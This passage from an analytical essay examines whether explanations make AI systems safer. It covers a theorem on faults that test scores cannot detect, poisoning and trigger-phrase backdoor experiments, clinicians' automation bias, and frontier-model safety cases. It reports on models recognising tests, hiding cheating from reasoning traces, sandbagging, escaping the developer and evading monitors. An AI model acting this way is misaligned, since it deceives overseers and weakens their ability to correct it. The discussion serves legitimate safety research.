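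Buijsman proposes requiring an explanation of the decision instead of the model, and using opaque systems for tasks that leave people able to explain their decisions. In one example, a health insurer automatically pays claims that its system scores highly. Employees assess all the others without the system's help, so they can explain every rejection to the customer. In another, a system suggests tests for patients who may have sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the doctor bases the diagnosis on the test results.

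These arrangements work well when the system's mistakes are harmless, as when the insurer pays a claim it could have refused. The sepsis system is harder to judge. The doctor can explain a diagnosis from the test results, but may not know why the system failed to suggest a test that would have changed it. Buijsman assumes that doctors will keep their own skill at choosing tests. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of both sides of the debate, likewise discourages opaque systems that act alone but doesn't reject all unexplained medical AI.

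### Two models with the same test results

The argument from reliability also depends on what tests can detect. Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026), in *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, proved that some faults can't affect any score calculated from a sample of inputs, correct answers and model outputs. Such scores include accuracy, calibration (whether events that a model gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time) and coverage (how often a set of possible answers contains the correct one). According to this "separation theorem", two models can get the same result on every such score but depend on different inputs and perform very differently in use.

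The proof uses an input, v, that is always zero in the test data. For a ventilator network, v might be 1 if the patient is on a new type of machine that the test hospital didn't have. Suppose a reliable model gives each patient a score s(x) and advises removing the breathing tube if the score is above zero. An altered model is identical except for its weight on v:

s′(x) = s(x) + 8v

Suppose the reliable model gives a score of −3 to a patient who isn't ready. In the test data v is 0, so the altered model also gives −3, and both advise waiting. On the new machine v is 1. The reliable model still gives −3, but the altered model gives 5 and advises removal.

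Suppose a hospital uses the models on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom are on the new machine. Half of those 200 are ready to come off it. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the reliable model is always right and never gives a score as low as −8.

| | Reliable model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in testing | 100% | 100% |
| Correct for 800 patients on old machines | 800 | 800 |
| Correct for 100 ready patients on the new machine | 100 | 100 |
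| Correct for 100 unready patients on the new machine | 100 | 0 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 90% |

The ten-point fall consists entirely of patients whose tubes come out too early. A better statistic wouldn't have revealed the fault, because both models give the same outputs on the same test data. A statistical test that rejects the altered model 5% of the time must also reject the reliable one 5% of the time.

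Shakhovska and colleagues checked the theorem on artificial data. Both models were 82.4% accurate in testing, but the altered one's accuracy fell to 40.9% when they activated the extra input. They also proved an approximate version for inputs that vary only slightly in the test data. When they checked this version, the two models' coverage differed by less than half a percentage point.

An attacker could plant such a weight, but it could also arise by accident. If an input is zero in every training example, the data provides no signal for correcting that input's weight.

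### Turning the input on

As Shakhovska and colleagues acknowledge, the theorem shows that such pairs of models can exist, not that they are common. They also limit it to what an assessor can learn from sampled data before anyone uses the system. A monitor that tracked the model in use would have data from patients on the new machine, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

It also doesn't apply to an assessor who can run the model on invented cases. The assessor could change v from 0 to 1 for one test patient. The altered model's score would jump from −3 to 5, which would expose the difference without anyone reading a weight. The model has only a few dozen inputs, so the assessor could easily test each one this way. Shakhovska and colleagues conclude that assessors can't certify closed models against this kind of fault unless someone has access to the models' internals. That holds if assessors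 may use only the sampled test data, but many closed models accept any input a customer sends.

The comparison in the proof is also somewhat uneven. The team measures how the models work by averaging their sensitivity to each input over a reference set in which every input varies, including v. An assessor who could compare the models' predictions on that same set could find the difference too.

The paper's "fidelity" score measures how closely a model's sensitivities match those of a trusted reference, which is different from faithfulness. The gradient is perfectly faithful to the altered model, since it correctly shows a weight of 8 on v. Without a trusted reference, an assessor would still have to decide whether that weight was a fault.

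Trying each input becomes impractical if the fault depends on a phrase. A vocabulary of 50,000 words allows 125 trillion three-word phrases, and an assessor who didn't know the phrase would be very unlikely to find it by chance. Access to the model's internals helps only if the method checks the right values. Suppose the altered model added 16 × max(0, v − 0.5) to the score instead of 8v. Setting v to 1 would still add 8, but the gradient with respect to v would be zero for every patient in the test data. A gradient-based explanation of those patients' scores would miss the fault. Formal verification could find it by checking every value of v from 0 to 1, if the network were small enough.

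The theorem is therefore a strong objection to assurance based only on scores from a representative sample. It is weaker against London, who also wants developers to look for conditions in which a system stops working, and against Durán and Jongsma, who want evidence of robustness as well as accuracy. It also gives Rudin some support, because anyone reading a short linear model would see the weight on v.

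### Poisoned training data

Shakhovska and colleagues also tested their argument on real text. They trained a simple classifier on messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, to predict which messages people would forward widely. They then simulated an attacker who adds a rare cue to some of the widely forwarded training messages, and later adds the same cue to other messages to make the model rate them highly.

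When 80% of the widely forwarded training messages contained the cue, the attack worked on 88% of messages, compared with 28% when none did. Coverage stayed at about 90%. Accuracy on validation messages, which the team had altered in the same way, rose from 73% to 89% because the cue made the task easier.

The team also measured how far the model's pattern of attributions drifted from that of a clean model. Across five strengths of attack, the drift rose from 0.10 to 0.18 and had a correlation of 0.79 with the attack's success. This is weaker evidence for the value of explanations than the correlation suggests, because the team's limit for acceptable drift was 0.20 and even the most heavily poisoned model would have passed. Validation accuracy was just as closely correlated with the attack's success, at 0.80 on the published figures, though most developers would not treat a rise in accuracy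 as a warning.

The individual attributions revealed more than the overall drift. Ten of the twenty features whose influence had grown most were fragments of the cue, so someone reading the list might well have noticed the attack.

In a separate experiment without an attacker, the explanation check detected a problem that the coverage check missed. A model trained on 300 messages passed on coverage, at 91%, but failed on attribution drift, at 0.33. Ordinary testing would also have shown that something was wrong, because the model's accuracy was 72%, compared with 87% for a model trained on 4,000 messages. On a set of Reddit posts, adding explanation measures to prediction measures helped to estimate the model's true error, increasing the share of variation in that error accounted for from 57% to 67%. On the Telegram messages, the share rose only from 74.8% to 75.5%.

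The team repeated the attack on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, by planting a trigger phrase in one class of its training messages. With the phrase in 20% of them, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, up from 39% with no poisoning. Coverage on clean messages barely changed, so it didn't reveal the attack. Neither did the explanations, which used Integrated Gradients to score the words in each clean message, because none of those messages contained the phrase. To catch the attack, an assessor would have needed messages that contained the phrase or a method that could find it from the model itself.

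## Do explanations help supervisors catch errors?

A fault that testing misses may still do no harm if the person using the system notices the bad output and overrides it. Many safety arguments depend on this person, and on the assumption that an explanation will help them tell good advice from bad. In experiments, explanations have often made people more willing to follow advice, but much less often made them better at rejecting wrong advice.

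### Three results to measure

An explanation can change how often people accept correct advice, how often they reject wrong advice, and how accurate the person and the system are together. Suppose a neural network gives doctors 100 recommendations on whether to remove a patient's breathing tube or wait, and 90 are right. Because there are only two options, a doctor who rejects wrong advice makes the right decision. These figures are invented to illustrate what might happen when the hospital adds explanations.

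| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted, out of 90 | 72 | 81 |
| Wrong advice rejected, out of 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Right decisions, out of 100 | 77 | 85 |

With the explanations, the doctors catch fewer errors than before, although they make eight more right decisions overall. The explanations would look successful in a study that reported only the total. The doctors would also have made 90 right decisions by accepting all of the AI's answers.

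If p is the share of advice that is correct, a is the share of correct advice people accept, and r is the share of wrong advice they reject, then for a choice between two options

joint accuracy = a × p + r × (1 − p)

When a system is usually right, the share of its errors that a supervisor catches has little effect on the combined accuracy of system and supervisor. But a safety case that relies on the supervisor usually depends on that share.

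### More trust in right and wrong advice

By 2020 several studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, people working alone correctly judged 51% of hotel reviews as genuine or fake. The AI got 87% right, and people with its help got 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have raised their accuracy, even if they ignored what the explanation said.

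Bansal and colleagues matched an AI's accuracy to that of its users. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether beer or book reviews were positive, or to answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its confidence, and some also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words in the review. On beer reviews, the AI alone was right 84% of the time and people alone 82%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw highlights 88%, a difference that was not significant.

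That total combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining only the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong. On the book reviews, however, highlights improved accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people could spot those mistakes without help, so the team suspects that they learned to trust the AI less.

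Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice and disregard evidence against it. It can be strong even when the advice comes without an explanation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and that of inexperienced ones from 79.7% to 19.8%.

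### Clinicians and a biased model

In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations could protect clinicians from a model with a known bias. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, which involved 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. They read case descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease.

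Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Predictions from an ordinary model raised this by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points with heat maps over the X-rays. The clinicians also saw predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which gave a high chance of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over.

The biased predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without heat maps and by 9.1 points with them, a difference that could easily have been due to chance. Some maps coloured bones outside the lungs because the model had detected the low bone density that comes with age. Clinicians could have taken this as a warning, but some still diagnosed pneumonia in patients who didn't have it.

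Other clinical experiments have had mixed results. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, a 2025 review, covers 13 studies of whether explanations affected performance. Five found an improvement, six found no effect, and two found that explanations made performance worse. Even an improvement may not show that explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* tested only correct advice, so agreeing with the AI more often could only improve accuracy.

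### Are people and AI better together?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It reported differences in performance as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). For tasks that involved choosing between fixed options, this second difference was −0.27.

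Receiving an explanation made no significant difference. However, the analysis grouped very different explanations together and had too few studies to test whether some kinds helped in some settings.

Whether the people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. Where people alone beat the AI, combining them improved performance further (0.46), but where the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (−0.54). In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. These results complicate human oversight, because a hospital is most likely to buy a system that outperforms its staff.

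*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with 50 physicians that had a similar result. Physicians who could consult a language model scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided group. These results don't prove that hospitals should remove the doctor, because joint accuracy usually counts all mistakes equally. A supervisor who wrongly overrules some harmless advice may still be worth having if they prevent a few deaths.

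### Explanations from language models

Language models explain their answers in fluent prose, which looks easier to judge than a heat map. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates a model's answers to science and mathematics questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Most participants couldn't confidently solve the questions themselves. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and about 25 people saw each kind of explanation.

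| What people saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 67.7% | 46.9% |

In Palod and colleagues' study, reasoning traces made people more likely to accept correct answers but did not change how often they accepted wrong ones. This is a weaker effect than the paper's conclusion that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. People were best at spotting wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the advantage over showing the answer alone was about seven judgements.

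*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Written explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. People rejected 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, but the difference was not significant.

An experiment with 101 American radiologists looks more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked them to diagnose 20 published cases with scans, some with help from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. Radiologists who saw the model's diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

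Spitzer and colleagues think GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists notice the model's errors, but their breakdown of the results gives little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the diagnosis 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the standard output. GPT-4 was also right more often when it wrote out its reasoning (80% of cases, compared with 75%). When the team looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning no longer gave a significant advantage, although this left fewer cases in which help could matter.

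A third group saw a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, each with a short justification. When the top diagnosis was wrong, they followed it at least 63% of the time. A justification for the second diagnosis isn't necessarily a reason against the first, so this result may be consistent with the benefit Palod and colleagues found from presenting both sides.

Users may also prefer an explanation that makes errors harder to find. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, asked 50 people to look for planted errors in reasoning written by GPT-5. With plain step-by-step reasoning, participants located 95.5% of the errors and wrongly reported errors in 7.7% of correct examples. With the most popular format, which began with a plan, they located 57.1% and wrongly reported errors in 19.2% of correct examples. Each percentage comes from fewer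 than 50 judgements, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a developer who chose a format based on users' preferences could easily choose badly. In *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT*, every kind of explanation made ten radiologists more willing to adopt a system, but that does not show that the explanations helped them catch its mistakes.

### Checking an answer without solving the problem

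*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a decision to the extent that it lets someone check the answer more easily than they could solve the problem themselves. In one example, an AI reports that there is a way through a maze and marks the route. Finding a route could take several minutes, but checking that the marked one crosses no walls takes seconds. If the route does cross a wall, the person ignores it and solves the maze unaided.

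How much a marked route helps depends on the question. A route that crosses a wall doesn't prove the maze has no solution. If the question is which of three exits is closest, a route to one of them isn't enough, because the person would still have to find the shortest routes to the other two.

A heat map on a chest X-ray usually doesn't make a model's diagnosis quicker to check. A doctor who sees colour over the lower left lung still has to read the X-ray to decide whether the patient has pneumonia, which was the original task. The map may expose a gross error, such as a model that responds to bones. But a model can give a wrong diagnosis even when the map highlights the right area, and a correct one when it doesn't.

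To support their argument, Fok and Weld classified 29 earlier results. In five, the explanation let people check the AI's answer, and in all five the person and AI together outperformed either alone. The same happened in three of the other 24, but in those three, people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and confidence. This pattern is suggestive, though Fok and Weld classified the results themselves after the outcomes were known.

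*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tests this more directly. Across five experiments, 731 people chose which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was wrong a fifth of the time. Highlighting the AI's route reduced over-reliance, the share of wrong suggestions that people accepted, in the largest mazes but not in smaller ones, where people could more easily find the way themselves. Giving the same route as a list of written directions didn't help, presumably because the list was tedious to follow.

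People also relied less on the AI when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. They therefore seem to over-rely on it partly because they choose to put in less effort. When the display turned the route blue after it crossed a wall, none of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong suggestion. But software that can detect an illegal route could reject it without relying on a person to notice the colour.

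Being able to check an answer can help language-model users too. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions and a model's answers. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links to sources made them rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

Heat maps sometimes help, which complicates the contrast with mazes. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, radiologists looked for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on diseased and healthy patients, was 83.8% with heat maps and 79.1% with predictions alone. Both groups found 90.4% of the disease, so the gain probably came from fewer false alarms. A heat map shows the radiologist where the suspected lesion is, and sometimes one look is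 enough to see that nothing is there. This supports Fok and Weld's argument, but it doesn't justify dismissing all heat maps. By contrast, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes a study of brain scans in which 35 neurosurgeons scored 87.7% with AI and 88.5% when they also had a map, which was not a significant gain.

An explanation can be useful for checking even if it isn't faithful, since the marked route through the maze is valid however the AI found it. A doctor using the ventilator network can't check in advance whether a patient will breathe unaided, but can check some of the facts behind the network's advice. If an explanation shows that the network relied heavily on a successful breathing trial, the doctor can check whether the patient had one. This could catch a result that a nurse entered in the wrong record, but it would do little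 to catch a bad prediction from correct data.

### What a safety case can claim about oversight

If a safety case relies on doctors reviewing every recommendation alongside its explanation, it needs evidence of how often they catch errors. If the network wrongly recommends removing the tube for 2% of patients and doctors catch 40% of those errors, 1.2% of patients will still have the tube removed too early. To bring this down to 0.5%, doctors would have to catch 75%. A usable safety claim would therefore include a measured catch rate, with its uncertainty, for trained users under working conditions.

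A hospital could test whether explanations help supervisors catch errors by planting wrong recommendations in simulated cases. The participants should resemble the people who will use the system. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 readings as clear, but only 7 when an AI raised false alarms. Very experienced readers rated 19 as clear in both conditions. Results from senior consultants would therefore be a poor guide to how junior doctors on the night shift would perform.

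The planted errors should also resemble the ones the network makes. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* used deliberately extreme unsafe recommendations and treated the rate at which doctors followed them as a lower bound. Doctors would probably accept subtler errors more often. In some test cases, the system should fail to raise an alarm, because automation bias can also lead people to do nothing when they receive no prompt (*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*).

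Working conditions are harder to reproduce, so a laboratory test is likely to overstate the share of errors that doctors catch. Between a fifth and a half of the advice was wrong in the maze, mammogram and exam-question experiments. A tired doctor who sees one bad recommendation a month may check much less carefully. The hospital should also record how often doctors reject correct advice, because a doctor could catch every error by rejecting all advice. To show that the explanation itself helps, the hospital needs a comparison group that sees only the recommendation and the network's confidence.

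People who catch every error in a small test could still have a substantial miss rate. If people miss a share m of errors, the chance that they catch all of n independent ones is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for m of about 3/n. The 15 people who saw the blue routes caught all 45 wrong suggestions, three each, but their true miss rate could still be nearly 7%. It could be higher, because three answers from one person aren't independent.

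If doctors catch few of the network's errors, that may affect whether a doctor who misses one deserves blame, but the safety case has to change either way. The developer could reduce the network's error rate, add an automatic check, or stop the network from giving advice in the cases where doctors miss the most errors.

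## What do explanations add to safety cases for frontier models?

The ventilator network gives the same advice for the same readings in a trial as on a ward, because the readings don't show which setting it is in. A language model receives far more information about its surroundings, often including signs that it is being tested. A model that detects these signs might behave well during the test and differently in use. Developers of frontier models, the most capable current general-purpose models, therefore want evidence from inside the model as well as test results.

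### When a model recognises a test

Suppose a model would take a harmful action at 1% of its opportunities, but never does so when it recognises a test. If it recognises a share q of its tests, then

rate of harm seen in testing = (1 − q) × 1%

In 1,000 tests, a developer would expect about seven harmful actions if q is 26%, but would probably see none if q is 99%. Finding none is therefore reassuring only if the developer has some idea of q.

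A model's reasoning trace may mention that a task looks like a test, but the experiments with hints showed that traces often leave out things that affected the answer. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents a tool that turns a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it works, into readable text. Researchers can check this text for signs that the model recognized a test without writing so in its trace. According to RoboRhythms' *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), the text indicated that Claude suspected a test in 26% of problems from a programming benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding, and under 1% of real conversations. Claude's visible reasoning mentioned none of these suspicions.

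The low figure for real conversations suggests that the tool doesn't produce such suspicions at random, since it would then have produced them there too. The tool may still be responding partly to the style of benchmark problems. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail. An autoencoder converts its input into another form, in this case English, and learns to recover the input from it. As with J.P. Morgan's compliance explanations, good recovery alone doesn't show that the words mean what a reader thinks they mean.

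Researchers can also suppress the internal signs that a model recognizes it is being tested, and see whether it behaves worse. Yalvaçer reports in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that Anthropic examined this for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026. If suppression makes a model misbehave more, its ordinary test results overstated how well it behaves. If its behavior doesn't change, that is reassuring, provided the suppression worked.

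A model can also mistake real use for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems under instructions that wrongly described the setting as a simulation.

### A safety case built on internal features

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that better interpretability could help developers set bounds on the errors a model might make. In 2024, *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components*, by Anthropic researcher Roger Grosse, outlined how a safety case might do this. It concerns future models that could cause catastrophic harm through misuse or by acting on their own. ("ASL-4" is a level in Anthropic's safety policy.) Grosse presented the sketches as hypothetical examples, not company plans, and wrote that none fully dealt with the risk of sabotage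 by the model.

The interpretability sketch has four main steps:

1. Researchers break the model's internal activity down into features, using a technique called dictionary learning. They pick out features "of high concern", such as one that represents an intent to carry out a harmful plan.
2. They show that these features help cause harmful behaviour. For instance, they train a test model to behave harmfully, switch the features off, and check that the harm stops.
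3. Anthropic watches for the features while people use the real model, both inside and outside the company.
4. If the features "activate more than a handful of times in deployment", Anthropic withdraws the model and goes back to a weaker one.

The argument has two premises: a model can't carry out a serious harmful plan without activating one of these features, and the monitor would detect the activation. If both are true and the monitor has found almost nothing, the model has almost never pursued such a plan. This conclusion concerns the model in use, so it avoids the problem of models recognising when they are being tested. It would also hold if the model's outputs and reasoning trace looked innocent. The withdrawal rule is clearer than most safety policies, which leave more room to argue about what a bad result means.

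The argument also depends on the features remaining reliable signs of intent. Grosse thought it implausible that a model could learn to control its own activations if training never rewarded it for doing so, but he accepted that a real safety case would have to justify that assumption. Developers would have to avoid training the model against the monitor's readings, because doing so could reward it for controlling its activations.

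### Finding a feature that almost never fires

Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill, an interpretability researcher, asked how anyone would find the features of high concern. The withdrawal rule works only if these features almost never fire in ordinary use, including use by novelists, historians and fraud investigators. If a model had ten million conversations a day and one of these features fired by mistake in one conversation per million, there would be ten false alarms a day, and Anthropic would have to withdraw a harmless model almost at once.

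But automated methods of labelling a feature currently need examples of it firing, and there may be none for a feature that almost never fires. Dictionary learning might not find such a feature at all, since it learns from the activity in its data.

To find a feature that represents a model's harmful intent, researchers could write scenarios in which the model plans something harmful. But the model might recognise the scenario as fiction or as a test, and the feature they found might represent stories about villains instead of the model's own intent. Researchers could also start from harmful outputs and trace which features contributed to them, as Goldowsky-Dill suggests, but a model that hardly ever produces harmful outputs would supply very few to study.

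The second step of the sketch also relies on results from a test model, which may not hold for the real one. Suppose a test model attempts 200 harmful acts, and switching off one feature prevents all of them. This is good evidence that the feature is necessary for acts of that kind in that model. But the safety case needs to show that every seriously harmful act by the real model requires at least one feature on the list. Researchers deliberately trained the test model to have its harmful aim, perhaps on a few thousand similar examples. A model that picked up a bad tendency during ordinary training might represent it differently, or have two ways of producing the same act, only one of which uses a monitored feature.

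Grosse also described a contest that would partly address this, in which one team trains misaligned models and tries to get them past the tests. This would evaluate the whole method instead of a single feature, but only on the kinds of misalignment that the team thought of and managed to create.

### The 2025 pilot report

Interpretability had a much smaller part when Anthropic wrote a real argument about one of its models. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, concluded that Claude Opus 4 posed a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage, meaning misaligned autonomous actions that contribute to a later catastrophe. They called it a risk report because they were describing the existing risk instead of arguing that it met a level fixed in advance. Samuel Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*,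 adds that "safety case" usually implies methods backed by decades of failure statistics, which AI safety does not have.

The team first planned three largely independent arguments, each meant to be sufficient on its own: that the model was incapable of catastrophic sabotage, that it had no intention of committing it, and that Anthropic would notice and stop any attempt. According to Bowman, none was strong enough to stand alone. Without monitoring, current models are already capable of some quite frightening things. He was fairly convinced that they have no hidden malign intentions, but couldn't exclude rare cases in which something in the context makes a model act out of character. And no frontier developer had all the infrastructure needed to show that it would catch every serious attempt.

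Interpretability would mainly have supported the argument about intentions. It is also hard to rule out rare failures with interpretability, because researchers can study a model's internals in thousands of situations and still miss the one in which it fails.

The team instead listed nine pathways by which sabotage could lead to catastrophe. Two involved undermining safety research, either by quietly underperforming or by tampering with particular projects. Two involved helping future misaligned models, through hidden flaws in code or altered training data. The other five were damaging leaks, a model copying itself out of the company, a model running inside the company without permission, sabotage at other AI developers, and interference with government decisions. For each pathway, the team gathered evidence from a few dozen small claims.

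The work took about six months and involved hundreds of people. Much of it was finding out who at Anthropic would see a given behaviour and what they would do about it. It revealed a file-permissions problem that nobody had been tracking and that mattered for two or three of the pathways. Bowman also says it identified an interpretability method that could make part of the argument much stronger, but that the company had not been prioritising.

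### What the outside reviewer doubted

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with Anthropic that the sabotage risk was very low. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, grouped the public evidence into seven categories, none specifically for interpretability. The categories included capability tests, an alignment audit, the model's behaviour in use and information about safeguards.

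Three general claims supported the assessment of every pathway. METR agreed that Opus 4 was unreliable on very complex tasks. It mostly agreed with the other two claims, that the model couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks and was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

METR worried most about reasoning simple enough for the model to do without writing it down, as many models did when they followed simple hints. Opus 4 might recognise a test, or lean towards a misaligned goal, with little or no written reasoning, and monitoring its traces wouldn't necessarily reveal this. METR thought such behaviour unlikely in Opus 4, partly because the model's abilities were limited. Evidence from inside the model would have helped most with this part of the argument.

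Training can also affect whether a trace is good evidence. Anthropic penalised Opus 4 when it caught the model cheating to get a high score. Cheating became rarer, and so did mentions of cheating in the traces. The model might have stopped cheating, or it might have learned to hide it. Anthropic argued that if the model had been learning to hide its cheating, mentions would have fallen faster than cheating, but both fell at the same rate. METR wasn't persuaded, because it isn't obvious what rates to expect from a model that is learning to hide its cheating.

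Before relying on the traces, METR gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm. METR asked, for example, whether training had rewarded traces for looking acceptable to people or penalised them for containing thoughts of deception, and whether the model did an unusual amount of computation between one written word and the next. Anthropic first replied that the training pressure on the traces was negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. An assessor could not have learned this from the traces alone, because they contain no record of what training rewarded.

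### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a more formal argument about two later models, Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased one called Model 2. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes its definition of misalignment in *Anthropic Risk Report*. Roughly, a computation inside a model is misaligned if it could affect the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it clearly objectionable. Such understanding might require "powerful interpretability tools that may not currently exist". The definition is sensible because it counts harmful scheming even when the output looks harmless. But it means Anthropic is arguing about something it can't yet observe directly, so it has to rely mostly on indirect evidence.

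The argument divides misalignment into three types: the known kind, an unknown kind that would appear in many situations, and an unknown kind that would appear only in particular contexts. For each type,

risk = chance that it exists × harm if it exists × share of the harm not prevented

Eight claims support the conclusion that the total is low.

| Claim | Main support |
|---|---|
| 1. The models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities | Limited capability: weak results when they try to reason or act without leaving signs |
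| 2. Known misalignment causes little expected harm | Behaviour: bad actions so far seem to serve the assigned task |
| 3. Severe, widespread misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed | Behaviour of these and earlier models, and training experiments |
| 4. Expected harm from unnoticed misalignment in particular contexts is low | The same evidence, with less confidence, and limited capability |
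| 5. Anthropic would probably prevent catastrophic harm from known or context-dependent misalignment | Monitoring and containment |
| 6. It is somewhat likely to prevent such harm from unnoticed, widespread misalignment | Monitoring, containment and Claim 1 |
| 7. The listed pathways cover the important threats | Judgement |
| 8. The risk that someone misaligns a model on purpose is low | Difficulty and lack of motive |

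None of the eight claims rests mainly on interpretability. It helps most clearly in judging whether the models recognised the tests. Mowshowitz thinks the text that Anthropic generated from activations gives some reassurance that the models weren't recognising the tests behind Claim 1 without saying so. Claim 3 depends on the same question, because it relies on a good alignment assessment as evidence that nothing is badly wrong. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

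Reasoning traces, another kind of explanation, support much more of the argument. As Mowshowitz notes, the case assumes that signs of misalignment will mostly appear in traces, which Anthropic monitors. Claim 1 justifies this assumption, since a model that could plan in secret would leave little for the monitor to find. Anthropic had already organised the evidence this way in April. The contents of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) on Mythos Preview list opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action as the relevant capabilities.

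Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail with it. Some invented figures show why this matters. Count a catastrophe as 1 unit of harm, and suppose that for a model without covert capabilities the risk is

0.05 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.001

A model that could hide its intentions would be more likely to have an unnoticed problem, could do more harm with it, and would be harder to stop. Its risk might be

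0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.09

If there is a 10% chance that Claim 1 is false, the overall risk is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.09, or about 0.01. That is ten times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the case where Claim 1 is false. Better internal evidence about covert capabilities would therefore improve the argument more than extra support for any claim that depends on them.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, though it thought the argument probably still supported "very low". Mowshowitz disagreed, and said the arguments had left him somewhat less confident that the risk was low because he had expected better ones.

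### Low risk, for a reason that may not last

METR published its assessment of the August report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

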